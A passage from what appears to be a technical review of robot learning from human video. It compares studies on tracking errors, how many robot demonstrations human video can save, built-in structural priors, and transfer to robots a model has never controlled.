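Fine motion may transfer poorly because of tracking errors as well as differences between hands. Kareer and colleagues' tracker misplaced points on the hand by about 3 centimetres on average in their own test recordings, enough to make a good grasp miss. Li and colleagues measured the effect of such errors using 532 videos of people cooking naturally, in which several cameras filmed the same hands. Policies trained with accurate hand positions from all the cameras succeeded in 41.5% of trials, compared with 24.7% for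 policies trained with positions estimated from one moving camera and 12.0% for those trained without human video.

Their results also suggest that human video can teach a robot more than what the task is. On five of the six tasks, every failure they examined in the robot-only policy was a near miss, in which the robot reached the object but then failed by a few centimetres. Adding human video fixed many of these failures. On the sixth task, pouring, the robot-only policy often failed even to reach the object, so this argument doesn't apply.

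The study gives a rough idea of how many robot demonstrations human video can save. Each training environment contributed 50 demonstrations per task.

| Robot demonstrations per task | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.0% | 41.7% |
| 250 | 32.5% | 53.6% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 66.1% |

With the videos, 250 robot demonstrations per task were as good as 500 without them. The margins of error are about 12 points, so the saving could be somewhat more or less than half. (The 41.7% and the 41.5% above come from different tables for the same method.)

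Human video seems to work best when some of it closely matches the robot's own data. In *EgoVerse* (2026), a study across several laboratories and robots, adding human data improved results only when the training data also included human and robot recordings of the same tasks in similar scenes.

*Ego4WAM* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) tried the reverse, starting with matching data and then adding broader video. With 500 matching human demonstrations and 100 robot demonstrations, a two-armed robot learned to fold cloth, succeeding in 80% of trials under familiar conditions. With only 20 robot demonstrations, it failed. Training the model first on a large and varied collection of human activities raised success with 20 robot demonstrations to 80%.

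The apparent fivefold saving reflects the whole training mixture, and how much of the saving came from the human data is unknown. The broader training also included about 90 hours of robot data, much of which could have been relevant. That data covered picking and placing objects and folding towels. Sun and colleagues used different objects and scenes in the test, but a robot that has folded towels has already learned a lot about folding cloth.

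They also found that variety has drawbacks. In a simulated benchmark, increasing the human data for 500 common tasks from 1,000 to 4,000 hours raised the robot's generalisation score from 5.0 to 7.8. Spreading 12,000 hours over 6,000 tasks raised it only to 7.0, and the score for precise work fell.

### Explicit structure against none, at equal data

The best evidence on whether built-in structure still helps comes from experiments that train two models on the same data and add structure to only one.

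Li and colleagues' network has a shared central part but separate input and output layers for human and robot actions. When both kinds of action used the same input and output layers, as in some well-known vision-language-action models, success fell from 41.5% to 17.5%. Separate layers matter in this case because the videos showed natural movements on other tasks, which often differed from what the robot should do. EasyMimic also benefited from separate layers. Li and colleagues also adjusted the robot's camera so that objects appeared at about the same size as in the videos.

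*GALA* (2026) represents the shape of each hand or gripper as 1,024 points in space, and a network learns a short code for how the points move between two moments. The network rebuilds the later shape from the code and the earlier shape. Because the earlier shape already shows what kind of hand it is, the code can mainly represent the movement. To encourage this further, the researchers rotate and rescale each pair of shapes together during training, and they also train the network on movements in reverse. The robot's policy then learns to predict these codes as well as its own actions.

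The shape information mattered most for fingers. When a small network recovered a robot hand's finger movements from the codes, its average error was 7.6 degrees with shapes and 15.1 degrees with images alone. In Yuan and colleagues' study, more human video did not improve this kind of motion.

*UniLatent* (2026) aligns what two robots see. A simulator renders both robots with their grippers in the same position, in the same scene. The encoder that turns the second robot's images into numbers, E₂, stays fixed, and the first robot's encoder, E₁, trains to minimise

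‖E₁(o₁) − E₂(o₂)‖²,

where o₁ and o₂ are the paired images. A policy that learns from the first robot's encoded demonstrations can then control the second robot directly. The comparison without structure uses one standard encoder for both robots and the same 300 demonstrations per task.

*LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) pretrains a model to predict movements in ordinary words, such as moving forward by 5 centimetres and tilting by 30 degrees. A simple program writes these descriptions from the recorded movements, so nobody has to label them. A small additional network converts the model's internal representation into motor commands. The comparison model has the same design and data but predicts compressed codes that have no meaning in language.

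| Study | Structure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Separate layers for human and robot actions | 17.5% | 41.5% |
| *GALA*, data from one robot | Hand shapes | 50.9% | 55.7% |
| *GALA*, data from people and three robot hands | A code shared by all hand shapes | 58.6% | 68.3% |
| *UniLatent*, two new arms | Matching representations of paired images | 12% | 76% |
| Zha and colleagues, three new robots | Actions in words | About half as much | Over 50% |

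Structure helped in every row, though only the first and third involve human data. *UniLatent* transfers skills between arms that each have seven joints and a two-jawed gripper, so they differ mostly in appearance. It also requires an accurate 3D model of both bodies.

Although these models are small, or have seen little data compared with Physical Intelligence's, two of the studies suggest that the advantage of structure doesn't disappear quickly with scale. In *GALA*, adding data from other bodies raised the success rate of the full method by 12.6 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for an earlier method that uses only images, so the full method's lead grew from about 8 points to 15. When Zha and colleagues trained models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the prediction error kept falling with model size for the version that expresses actions in words, while the version with compressed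 codes stopped improving and then got worse.

Some projects that pretrain on human video at scale also use geometric priors. *Vision-Language-Action Pretraining from Large-Scale Human Videos* uses the human hand as a template for robot hands and places videos from different cameras in a common space before training.

All of these studies use much less structure than an explicit prior over rewards or a feasibility score provides. The structure specifies which parts of two bodies or two pictures correspond, but not what the person was trying to do, what else they could have done, or which movements the robot can't make.

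### Robots that the model has never controlled

Pretraining on many robots doesn't guarantee that a model can control a new one. Zha and colleagues tested five publicly available versions of vision-language-action models on three robots absent from their training data. One of the robots was a Franka, a very common arm, but with a different gripper and a wrist camera in a new place. All five scored zero on all three robots.

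The new bodies may not explain all of the failures. Most of these models also failed on a robot in Zha and colleagues' training data, and the only one that did well had received extra training for that robot. Public models often need this fine-tuning to be useful. But even the model that did well on the familiar robot scored zero on the others. Several of the models already represented actions as gripper movements, so a shared action format was not enough to make them work on new bodies.

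In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues report much better transfer with a later Physical Intelligence model, whose training data includes egocentric human video. The model folded shirts with two large UR5e arms, although its training data had no recordings of these arms folding laundry. It succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators steering these arms through the task for the first time. Unlike the robots in Zha and colleagues' test, the UR5e arms appeared in the model's training data for other tasks. The model therefore had to combine a known body with a task learned from other bodies, which is easier than controlling an unknown robot.

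This model also has additional structure, a second network that can generate pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, with the target robot's own arms in them. These pictures improved the folding and serve the same purpose as the predicted states in Demo-JEPA.

The training data also includes labels for each recording's speed, its quality on a scale from one to five, and where the robot made mistakes. To test these labels, Ai and colleagues trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of their laundry recordings. With the labels, performance kept improving as they added worse recordings, but it could decline when they added the same recordings without labels. The labels are a simple kind of assumption about the demonstrator, since they let the model treat a clumsy fold as a mistake rather than as what the demonstrator intended.

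The model sometimes adapted its strategy to the robot it controlled. On the smaller robot, operators held a bag open with one arm and put a shirt in with the other. On a single UR5e arm, the model picked the shirt up and dropped it in from above, using the arm's greater reach. It also grasped shirts from directly above, whereas the operators of the smaller robot had tilted the gripper.

This is close to what the three-joint arm needs at the bookshelf. But the demonstrators here were other robots under human control, and any way of getting the shirt into the bag was acceptable. If the book has to stay low, a model that readily switches strategies needs a way to detect that going over the stack breaks the demonstrator's rule.
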